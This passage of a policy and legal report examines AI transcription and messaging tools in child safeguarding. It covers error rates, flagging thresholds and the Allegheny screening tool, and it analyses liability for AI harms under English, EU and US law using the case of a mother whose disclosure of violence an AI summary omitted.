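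The mother's disclosure would not trigger this duty, because it concerned violence by one adult against another, but a teenager's message disclosing abuse to the same agent might. If the agent left the abuse out of its summary, the nurse might not know there was anything to report. Failing to report is not a crime under the Act, but it can lead to a ban on working with children or a referral to a professional regulator. Obstructing a report is a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years, but only for someone who intends to prevent the report, so an accidental omission by software would not qualify.

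### AI-written records in social work

Both duties depend on a person finding out what someone has said. Social workers increasingly use AI transcription tools to write the record of it. CARE (2026), a Christian policy charity, reports that 85 local authorities use these tools, citing a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law, researchers for that study interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

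Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that social workers were enthusiastic about the tools, which they said saved time on administration, helped them build better relationships with the people they supported and improved their balance between work and home. However, their views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who should oversee them. There was no consensus on when it was appropriate to use them in statutory work, which includes child protection. Councils' evaluations focused more on efficiency than on outcomes for people.

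CARE describes some serious errors, including official records that wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. Such a warning could affect whether a council trusts a parent to care for a child, and the parent may not know it is in the record. The interviews cannot show how common these errors are. Social workers could describe only the mistakes they had noticed, so the study probably reveals more about invented statements than about omissions.

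Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the social workers generally assumed they were fully responsible for what the tools wrote. They disagreed, however, about how much checking the output needed, so one could compare every summary with the recording while another only skimmed the summaries. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) describes a lack of training and guidance. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Institute's warning that practitioners could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in the notes.

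The Institute wants the government to require public reporting on these tools, broaden the pilots and set up a centre to gather evidence on AI in public services. These measures could help councils choose better tools, but social workers who are already approving summaries still need to know how carefully to check them.

The Social Care Institute for Excellence heard similar concerns in adult social care. Its August 2026 report, by Lacey, draws on four discussions with technology suppliers, two with other organisations in the sector and a meeting of 54 people from councils and the wider sector. The report is a briefing, not formal research, and the suppliers had a commercial interest in the subject. Contributors insisted that the professional must remain accountable for the record, but they could not yet define what meaningful review looks like in a busy team.

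They wanted councils to check both the transcript and the summary for accuracy, bias, disrespectful language and critical omissions. The two need separate checks because a tool can record every word correctly and then change a person's voice in the summary. If a six-year-old says, "When Daddy shouts I go under the bed," a summary might read, "The child described conflict at home." That sentence is defensible, but it omits who shouts, what the child does and that the child is afraid. If the council keeps only the summary, a later reader cannot recover the child's words. Lacey's contributors saw fuller records and transcripts as a way to settle disputes about what someone said, although a full transcript also gives anyone who obtains it more to misuse.

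Consent to recording was the most prominent theme. The law may let a council share a mother's information without her agreement, but that does not settle whether a practitioner should use an AI tool to record a conversation with her. Contributors doubted that consent is always meaningful when people depend on a service or do not understand what the AI does. A mother at a child protection meeting might also fear that refusing would make her look uncooperative. Some people lack the mental capacity to agree or object. The contributors left open whether anyone should use these tools in safeguarding work or mental capacity assessments and, if so, with what limits.

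Public opinion is also divided. Meers and colleagues surveyed 1,127 carers in England for *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026), asking about manual notes, fully automated notes and automated notes that a person reviews. They sorted attitudes into four types: enthusiasts, cautious adopters, pragmatists and the resistant. A council that treats silence as agreement will record some people who object.

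### What a flag means when abuse is rare

A health service worried about missing abuse could use software to read every message and flag those that might mention it. The value of each flag would depend heavily on how common abuse is among the people sending the messages.

Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 cases involve abuse. The software flags 90 per cent of those cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 per cent of the other cases unflagged (its specificity).

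| | Abuse | No abuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The probability that a flagged case involves abuse is:

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15

About 15 per cent of the flags are therefore right. There are 99 times as many cases without abuse as with it, so wrongly flagging 5 per cent of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90 per cent of the cases with abuse. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that the software classifies 95 per cent of cases correctly, although software that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent correctly.

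The share of the software's flags that are right would depend on how common abuse is. Two-thirds would be right if 10 per cent of cases involved abuse, but fewer than 2 per cent would be right if only 0.1 per cent of cases did. A vendor that tested its product on referrals to children's services, where abuse is relatively common, could not promise the same results for routine messages about feeding and appointments.

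The ten missed cases are hard to find because they are spread among 9,415 unflagged ones, or about 1 in 940. If staff checked a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases, they would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the ten in it. Even if the sample did contain one, staff would identify it only if they could establish that abuse had happened.

### Where to set the threshold for acting

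Whether a flag that is right 15 per cent of the time justifies action depends on how bad it is to act when there is no abuse, compared with failing to act when there is.

Let p be the probability that a case involves abuse. C(false) is the harm done by acting when there is no abuse, and C(missed) is the harm done by not acting when there is. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C(false), and not acting has an expected harm of p × C(missed). Acting is better when:

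p × C(missed) > (1 − p) × C(false)

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(missed))

If a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The flag's 15 per cent probability is well above that, so the service should act. If a miss is only five times worse, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 per cent, and the same flag does not justify acting.

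| How many times worse a miss is | Threshold for acting | Act on a flag that is right 15% of the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No |
| 5 | 17% | No |
| 20 | 5% | Yes |
| 100 | 1% | Yes |

An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and discourage a parent from asking for help again. Missed abuse can end in a child's death. How to weigh these harms is a value judgement, so informed people can disagree about it even when they agree on every probability, and more data about the software would not show which row is correct.

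Any probability threshold for acting on a safeguarding concern implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody discusses it. A threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad, so a threshold of 50 per cent implies that the two are equally bad, and a threshold of 20 per cent implies that a miss is four times as bad. A care provider that accepts the vendor's default threshold also accepts its implied judgement about how bad it is to miss an abused child, which an engineer may have chosen for convenience. A named senior person at the care provider should approve the ratio, record the reasons and be ready to defend them to a family or a coroner.

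The right ratio depends on the action. Reading a message takes about two minutes, so a service might judge a missed disclosure 1,000 times worse than an unnecessary reading. Staff should then read any message with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a disclosure. The probability for unflagged messages is 10/9,415, just above that threshold, so staff should read those too. This would take about 314 hours and find at most ten more disclosures. If nurses would have to cancel home visits to find those hours, each unnecessary reading does more harm than two minutes suggests, and the threshold rises. Removing a baby from home needs much stronger evidence, and a court normally decides.

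The formula also assumes that acting on a true case prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the benefit of acting falls from 20 units to 10 and the threshold rises from about 5 to about 9 per cent. Some actions make a true case worse. For example, sending a letter about the abuse to the mother's home would become more dangerous as the probability that her partner was violent increased, so no threshold could justify it.

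### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is an earlier example of software and people making such decisions together. In August 2016 it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help call workers decide which reports about children to investigate. The tool used public records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. The highest scores led to an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to override them. The score predicted later events in the child protection system, such as a foster placement, rather than abuse itself. It could therefore reflect officials' past decisions as well as danger to children.

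In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied whether call workers noticed bad advice from the tool. A software fault had caused the tool to miscalculate its inputs for some reports and display the wrong score. The researchers compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have shown. They found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

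This is encouraging evidence about human judgement, but the workers could recognise a score that did not fit because they had the caller's account and the family's records. The nurse who approved the mother's letter had only an on-screen summary, which agreed with the letter.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated that the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20 per cent if it had followed the tool alone. With call workers making the decisions, the difference was 9 per cent. This shows that automating the threshold would have changed which families the county investigated. The smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were better, because nobody knows the true rate of abuse in either group.

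Allegheny County replaced the original model with a revised version in 2018. Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against people with disabilities. The county was still using it at the time.

### Human thresholds and automated alerts

The first argument for keeping threshold decisions with people is that they involve a value judgement about how many missed cases to tolerate. A family can ask a safeguarding lead to explain that judgement, and the lead can defend or change it. The Department for Education's draft guidance for England also leaves the exception for detriment to a practitioner's professional judgement, on behalf of the organisation. The practitioner may know things that are not in the record, such as that a father has just left prison or that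 a mother always writes cheerfully when he is in the room. A wrong threshold in software also affects more families than one practitioner's bad judgement, because it applies to every case the software handles.

But human thresholds also have faults. Two nurses may treat the same message differently without either recording why. Reviewers also miss a lot, as Biro and colleagues found, especially when what they are looking for is rare. An organisation that leaves the decision to a nurse but allows 22 seconds for each message has in effect set a very high threshold for noticing abuse.

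The case for automated alerts is strongest when nobody would otherwise read the messages. Software can examine all 10,000 messages with the same settings at any hour, and the service can test and adjust those settings. In the screening example, nurses would need about 20 hours to read the 585 flagged messages at two minutes each. Those messages would contain 90 of the 100 disclosures, so nurses would spend about 13 minutes reading for each disclosure they could find.

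Alerts can also mislead staff. After seeing dozens of false flags, a nurse may start dismissing them without reading the message. An unflagged message may look safe, but a parent who fears that someone else reads her messages may hint at abuse in words the software does not recognise. Families in this position could be the ones in most danger.

Most of the disagreement concerns what happens after the alert. If a flag automatically sends a referral to children's services, 495 families in the example are referred unnecessarily. If it only shows the original message to a nurse, those families lose only some privacy, and the nurse can judge what the message means. The care provider still has to choose a threshold for the alert, but the threshold can be low because a false alarm then does so little harm.

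In the mother's case, the alert software would have to check her original message, because the summary contained nothing to flag. A flag should hold the letter and the entry in the baby's record until a nurse with safeguarding training has read the message. The nurse could then find a safe way to contact the mother, decide with colleagues what to share with children's services, and restrict the entry so the mother's partner could not see it.

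At 90 per cent sensitivity, the software would miss one in ten such messages. If staff had to read the original message before sending any letter, they would have a second chance to catch the disclosure. A nurse who opened this message would have found two plain sentences about violence. For messages that lead to no letter, the alert might be the only safeguard. If the service had set its threshold too high to catch a brief disclosure, whoever approved that setting would have to explain it to the mother.

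## Who is liable under current law

If the mother's partner read the letter and attacked her, she would need a legal claim against a person or an organisation, not just an explanation, to get compensation. English law offers several kinds of claim, and she would have to prove different things for each.

### The Legal Statement of July 2026

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. The best guide to how they may decide future cases is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The Statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on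 cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*).

The Statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", regardless of the technology inside the system. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists three features that the Taskforce thinks create legal uncertainty: inputs do not predictably determine outputs, the system's reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over what it produces. The Taskforce concludes that existing law, mainly contract and negligence, can deal with most claims about harm from AI.

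Contract law helps few patients. NHS patients have no contract with the hospital that treats them or with its vendors, so most people injured in NHS care will rely on negligence claims. A private patient has a contract with the clinic, which must provide its services with reasonable care and skill.

### Whether anyone owed a duty of care

In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused the harm.

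Health services owe their patients a duty of care that extends to administrative work. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, although a nurse would have assessed him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. The Supreme Court held that the hospital was negligent in giving him misleading information. An AI agent that misinforms patients about appointments could expose a hospital to a similar claim.

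Safeguarding claims often fail because the family cannot show that the council owed the child a duty of care. The Supreme Court held in *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019) that a council does not owe this duty merely because it has legal powers to protect the child. The family must show something more, for example that the council took on responsibility for the child's safety or made the danger worse. A family could therefore struggle to sue a council whose AI tool left abuse out of an assessment.

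For the same reason, the mother has a stronger claim about the letter than about the missing disclosure. The health service added to the danger from her partner by sending the letter, whereas it failed to protect her from an existing danger by leaving her disclosure out of the record. Being its patient would help her with both claims, but the one about the disclosure is less certain.

She might also have a claim under the Human Rights Act 1998 if the service knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk of serious violence and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. She could argue that the service should have known because her message was in its system. She would normally have one year to bring this claim, compared with three for a negligence claim about an injury.

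### The standard of care for practitioners

Courts judge a practitioner's care by tests from two cases about doctors. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis, so a doctor who follows a common but indefensible practice can still be negligent.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the Taskforce's statement to clinical negligence. A court will hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done and will consider regulators' guidance. The Taskforce's statement describes the standard of care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". A practitioner who does not understand the AI tool, or does not properly oversee its outputs, is more likely to be found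 negligent.

A practitioner can also be negligent for not using AI. The Statement's example is a radiologist who ignores a system that is effective at finding tumours. A court might find that the radiologist fell below the standard of care if there was no logical reason for that choice. Clyde & Co acknowledge that this is in tension with the demand for human oversight, since the system may be more accurate than the person checking it. They expect courts to resolve this by asking, under *Bolam*, whether responsible colleagues would have acted the same way.

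That test is hard to apply while practice is still forming. In the mother's case, the health service might find experienced nurses who also approve AI summaries without opening the messages. Her lawyers would then argue that the practice fails *Bolitho*, because a nurse who reads only the summary cannot see what it left out. They would have a weaker case against the nurse herself if her rota allowed only 22 seconds for each message.

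### When the care provider is liable

The mother could sue the health service instead of the nurse. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. The health service cannot be vicariously liable for the AI agent, which has no legal personality and so cannot commit a legal wrong.

The service could also have been negligent itself, for instance by buying an unsuitable tool, failing to train staff or letting them approve a whole batch at once. This claim would fit the facts better than one blaming the nurse, because it does not require her to have done anything wrong.

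A third basis for liability is the non-delegable duty that some organisations owe to people in their care. They can give the work to someone else but remain legally responsible for whether that person does it carefully. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the Statement's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in the tool.

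Lawyers appear to disagree about how far this duty extends. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the organisation is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Clyde & Co, however, expect a claim to fail if a clinician reasonably relied on an output that turned out to be wrong. The two views may be compatible if liability depends on whether the vendor was careless. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), the leading case on non-delegable duties, the Supreme Court held a school's education authority answerable for an outside contractor's negligence. On that reasoning, a trust would be liable for a vendor's careless testing even if its own staff did nothing wrong, but might not be liable if the vendor had also been careful. No court has yet decided whether the duty covers an AI error that happened without anyone's negligence.

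### Proving that the breach caused the harm

The injured person must prove both that someone was careless and that proper care would have been more than 50 per cent likely to prevent the harm.

Suppose the mother's injuries are worth £100,000 in compensation. She receives the full amount if the court finds a 60 per cent chance that she would have avoided the attack had the nurse read her message, but nothing if it finds a 40 per cent chance. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to award a patient a share of the damages for losing a chance of a better outcome.

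Evidence that people are poor at catching AI errors could therefore help a negligent defendant. Most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed a given error in a draft message, so a hospital might argue that even a careful reviewer would probably have missed the error at issue. The mother could reply that proper care includes giving the reviewer enough time to open the original message, and that her message was clear.

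Clyde & Co note that if a clinician misused a tool, the court has to decide what the tool would have produced with proper use, which is difficult because a probabilistic system may not produce the same output again. The claimant needs evidence of what would probably have happened, but does not need certainty.

English law sometimes relaxes the causation test. Mishcon de Reya explain that when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, it may be enough that each breach "materially contributed to the damage", even if none was necessary or sufficient by itself. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. The mother may not need the relaxed test, because the letter would probably not have gone out if either the vendor or the service had taken more care, so she could meet the ordinary test against both.

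A defendant can also ask the court to reduce the compensation if the injured person was careless. The Statement's example is someone who follows an AI system's driving route despite knowing it is hazardous and avoidable. This defence is more likely to matter for a patient who knowingly follows dangerous advice from a health app than for a mother who reported violence in writing.

### Negligence claims against vendors and model developers

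The mother could sue the vendor directly. According to SCL, the Taskforce thinks developers of task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care to people their products harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating autonomously. A company that sells an agent to answer parents' messages can foresee that some parents will disclose abuse.

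The company that made the underlying language model is less exposed to liability. The Taskforce considers that such developers will generally not be liable when harm results from a use they could not foresee, or one that somebody else failed to test. A developer that knows only that a customer builds office software has little reason to test whether the model leaves out disclosures of violence. It would be more exposed if it had advertised the model for summarising patients' messages.

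The mother would still have to prove that the vendor was careless. The vendor would hold most of the evidence, including its test results, its records of earlier complaints and the instructions it gave the model. A court can order the vendor to disclose these, but her lawyers would have to pay experts to interpret them. If the records showed that the vendor had tested thousands of realistic messages and found almost no omissions, her claim might fail even though the tool had omitted information in her case.

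### The software gap in product liability

In English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product strictly liable for the death, injury or damage to private property it causes, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. They must still prove the defect, the harm and that one caused the other. But the Act was written for physical goods, and the Taskforce concludes that it typically covers AI only when the AI is part of a tangible product. For example, according to Clyde & Co, a scanner with built-in AI may be a product, but a chatbot used by a clinician may not be.

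Current law may leave a patient harmed by an AI error without compensation. Suppose a hospital uses an online tool that reads scans, and the tool misses a tumour. If the radiologist relied on the tool reasonably, the hospital chose and monitored it properly, and the vendor tested it with reasonable care, nobody was negligent. The software is not legally a product, so the patient cannot use the product liability rules, which don't require proof of negligence. If a manufacturer had installed the same software in a scanner, the patient could have claimed against the manufacturer under those rules.

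Even for physical products, a wrong result does not prove a defect. Under the Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Between 1 and 3 per cent of blood donations carried the virus, and for some of the time no test could detect it. The High Court still held that the infected blood was defective, because the public had not accepted the risk. Later judges have given more weight to a product's benefits and to what its maker could achieve. A vendor could cite those decisions to argue that nobody is entitled to expect a diagnostic tool to be right every time. A patient could reply that the public has never accepted a known rate of missed cancers.

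The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, which its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe as "no longer fit for purpose". The Commission provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products however the supplier delivers them. According to its project page, *Product liability*, responses are due by 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to publish a final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to change the law, so the gap will probably remain for some time.

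### Who pays when an NHS patient claims

NHS Resolution expects patients to be far more likely to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the company that made the AI. Patients have good reason to do this because the hospital owes them a clear duty, is vicariously liable for its staff and cannot delegate its responsibility for their care. It can also draw on funds from NHS Resolution's schemes, whereas a small vendor may have little money or insurance.

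The schemes cover the full range of NHS clinical services, including care that involves AI, subject to their usual terms. Hospital trusts remain covered when they diagnose, treat or care for NHS patients in a trial or pilot. Cover also continues if an employee uses an unapproved AI tool while treating an NHS patient. This protects the patient's compensation, but the employee may still face discipline. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence after someone has wilfully broken the rules.

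An NHS organisation that pays a claim may try to recover the cost from the vendor. NHS Resolution advises members to require enough indemnity cover from vendors and to agree a clear route of recovery in the contract. A member that agrees to carry the vendor's risk may face additional liability.

Without such a contract, the organisation can use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one defendant recover a fair share from another who is liable for the same damage. This works only if the vendor is also liable to the patient. Because of the software gap, a trust that pays under its non-delegable duty may have to prove that the vendor was negligent before it can recover anything under the Act. If the vendor has agreed by contract to cover such losses, the trust does not have to prove negligence.

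NHS Resolution also warns that product liability law may not cover delayed harm, because it may take several years to discover that an AI device has caused an injury. The right to claim under the 1987 Act generally ends ten years after the producer supplied the product, even if the patient has not yet discovered the harm, as could happen when a tool misses a slow-growing disease.

### Which note-taking products are medical devices

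A medical device must meet safety rules before anyone can sell it, and its manufacturer must report serious incidents to the regulator. Whether software counts as a device depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer intends, not on how harmful its errors could be. That purpose must be medical, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease.

Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on tools that listen to consultations, a product that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation is probably a medical device, because it selects and rewrites information that clinicians may act on. A product that only turns speech into text, which a qualified user can easily check, is probably not one.

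| Product | Is it likely to be a medical device in England? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation or word-for-word transcription | No | It records speech, and the user can check the text |
| Summary of a medical consultation by generative AI | Yes | It processes information that may inform care |
| Note with a suggested diagnosis or treatment | Yes | It has a medical purpose |
| Write-up of a social worker's home visit | Usually no | Its purpose is social care, not medicine |
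| Agent that only moves appointments | Usually no | Its purpose is administrative |

The agent in the mother's case is hard to classify because its vendor could describe it as an appointment tool, yet it also wrote a summary for a baby's health record. If a hospital buys an administrative product and uses it for clinical work, nobody may have assessed it for that use.

Medical device status offers less protection than the term suggests. In Great Britain, manufacturers can place many software products in the lowest risk class, where they declare compliance themselves, without an independent check. Device status also does not determine who must pay compensation. An online summarising tool can be a medical device under the safety rules without being a "product" under the 1987 Act, and a practitioner can be negligent in using a transcription tool that is not a medical device.

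### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, closes most of the gap in liability for software in its member states. It treats software and AI systems as products, including software that customers use online. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules.

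Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) explains that the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. First, once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. Second, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

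If the mother lived in an EU country that had adopted these rules, and her health service had started using the agent in January 2027, she would not have to show that anyone was careless. She could ask the court to order the vendor to disclose its tests on messages that mention violence. If the vendor refused, it would have to prove that the agent was not defective.

Compensation covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Neither distress that falls short of a recognised condition nor the disclosure of a secret is enough for a claim. People can claim against the manufacturer and certain other companies in the supply chain, but usually not against the hospital that used the product. A hospital that substantially modifies the software could be treated as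 its manufacturer. The developer of a defective component can also be liable, so patients may be able to claim against the company behind the language model.

According to the recitals to the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), people can still sue under national law on other grounds, such as contract or a hospital's fault.

A private party normally can't use a directive against another private party until a national law implements it, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania were the only three of the 27 member states that had finished implementing the directive. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung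 des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Wolf Theiss reports that in November Austria had only a ministry's draft, and Bulgaria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. The Bulgarian draft would apply retroactively if parliament passed it late.

National laws will also differ in some respects. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but Finland will continue to exclude this defence. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to trigger the presumptions, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

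The directive does not apply in England. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement it, so patients in Belfast may gain more rights against a software vendor than patients in Birmingham have.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates vendors and care providers but does not give injured people a general right to compensation. Authorities can fine either party for breaching its duties, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches. The Act can still help a claimant indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

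For high-risk systems, the Act gives the two parties different duties, including the human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26.

| Stage | Vendor ("provider") | Care provider ("deployer") |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test the system, document it and complete the required conformity assessment | Assign competent overseers; for some public uses, assess the effect on people's fundamental rights |
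| During use | Supply clear instructions, design the system to keep logs, and monitor its performance | Follow the instructions, ensure that input data under its control is suitable, and keep logs for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Correct, withdraw or recall the system, and report serious incidents | Stop using the system if it presents a risk, and inform the vendor and the authorities |

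A care provider can take on the vendor's duties under the EU AI Act by selling or using another company's system under its own name, substantially modifying it, or repurposing it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For example, a hospital might buy a general writing assistant and set it up to rank emergency patients by urgency. Emergency triage is on the Act's high-risk list, so the hospital would become the system's "provider". It would then need technical documentation and test results that it may be unable to get from the original vendor.

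Most of these duties do not apply yet. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Until those dates, a patient in the EU cannot cite a breach of the postponed duties. Other parts of the Act already apply, including transparency rules for some AI systems and documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models.

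### Who answers for a wrongful disclosure

Data protection law divides responsibility between the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A health service that uses an AI agent to answer patients is normally the controller, and the vendor is normally the processor. These roles depend on what each party does, so a contract cannot make the vendor a processor just by calling it one. If the vendor uses patients' messages for its own purposes, such as training its products, it becomes a controller for that use.

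The controller has the main duty to use data lawfully, accurately and securely, and must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. The controller must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to someone is high, the controller must tell that person as well. A processor must inform the controller of a breach without undue delay.

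Anyone who suffers harm from a breach of these rules can claim compensation, including for distress. The controller is liable for harm caused by unlawful processing it was involved in. The processor is liable only if it broke a duty the law places on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. If both are responsible for the same harm, the claimant can recover the whole amount from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. A party escapes liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

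This last rule helps the claimant, who would have to prove who was at fault in a negligence claim. In the mother's case, the health service might argue that it sent a letter to the right person at the address she had given. She could reply that she had warned in her message that the home was dangerous, so the service failed to handle her data securely and fairly. The service is the natural first defendant because it chose to use the agent and decided that letters could go out. The vendor would be at greater risk of liability if it had changed the mailing rules without the service's permission.

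In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator had made a similar mistake by posting police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The Court of Appeal held that the officers could claim without proving that anyone had opened the envelopes, and that the law set no minimum level of seriousness for such claims. But their fear of misuse had to be well founded. A woman who has just reported her partner's violence would have little difficulty showing that hers was.

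Vendors can also face penalties directly. In March 2025 the UK authority fined Advanced, an IT supplier to the NHS, about £3.1 million for security failures before a ransomware attack. It was the authority's first fine against a processor. The stolen data included instructions for entering the homes of 890 people who received care at home.

If an AI tool invents an allegation against the mother's partner and the service sends it to the police, he might sue for defamation. Mishcon de Reya report that the Taskforce thinks someone is more likely to count as a publisher of an AI-generated statement if they manually reviewed it first. A practitioner's approval can therefore increase legal exposure as well as reduce the risk of error. The law protects many honest reports to authorities that have a duty to receive them, so the risk of a claim should not discourage a practitioner from reporting a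 genuine concern.

### How American law differs

In the United States, malpractice law is mostly state law. As in England, a patient must usually prove that a doctor fell below the professional standard of care and that this caused an injury. A doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation can therefore be liable if a competent colleague would have rejected it. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' mistakes, but many doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital responsible. Some states cap compensation for pain and suffering.

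Product liability law also varies by state, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that distinction, a patient might succeed with a claim that a medical tool's design hid the original message, but have more difficulty with a claim about the wording of a summary.

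Two other rules can protect manufacturers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company can often meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal law blocks many state claims about devices that have passed the regulator's strictest approval process. Most AI devices reached the market through less strict routes, so this protection often does not apply to them.

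American patients have fewer rights when their information is wrongly disclosed. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, distinguishes "covered entities", such as hospitals, from the "business associates" that handle data for them, much as European law distinguishes controllers from processors. Regulators can penalise both, but HIPAA does not let patients sue for compensation. A patient in the mother's position would have to sue under state law, for example for negligence or breach of confidence.

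## How responsibility should be divided between vendor and care provider

Negligence and product liability law determines who pays after an injury, but it is little help to a vendor and a care provider deciding beforehand who should test, monitor or stop an agent. If nobody assigns those jobs, each party can assume the other is doing them.

### Principles that can conflict

Arguments about how to divide responsibility usually appeal to one of five principles. They assign responsibility to the party that controlled the cause of the harm, knew about the risk, could have prevented the harm most cheaply, benefits from the system, or can afford to compensate the patient. The principles are easy to apply when they all point to the same party, but they often point to different ones.

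A care provider may control what an AI agent sends without knowing the agent's faults. Suppose three hospitals have told a vendor that its agent omits brief mentions of violence, and a fourth hospital, unaware of this, lets the agent send letters. That hospital controls the letters, but only the vendor knows why they are dangerous. Because the vendor can email a warning more easily than it can take over the hospital's letters, it should have a duty to warn, and the hospital should have a duty to act on the warning. If the vendor says nothing, the hospital has no reason to intervene.

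The principle of cheapest prevention comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could most cheaply have avoided it. An American judge, Learned Hand, had earlier expressed the value of a precaution as a formula. A precaution is worth taking if:

B < P × L

A precaution is worth taking if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L). Suppose a vendor with 50 customers could make its agent hold any letter that answers a message about violence. This would cost the vendor £60,000 and, over the life of the contracts, prevent two injuries worth £100,000 each, so the precaution would be worth taking. If each customer had to build its own check for £10,000, it would expect to prevent only £4,000 of harm and might reasonably decide against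 it. In this example, the precaution makes economic sense only if the vendor takes it.

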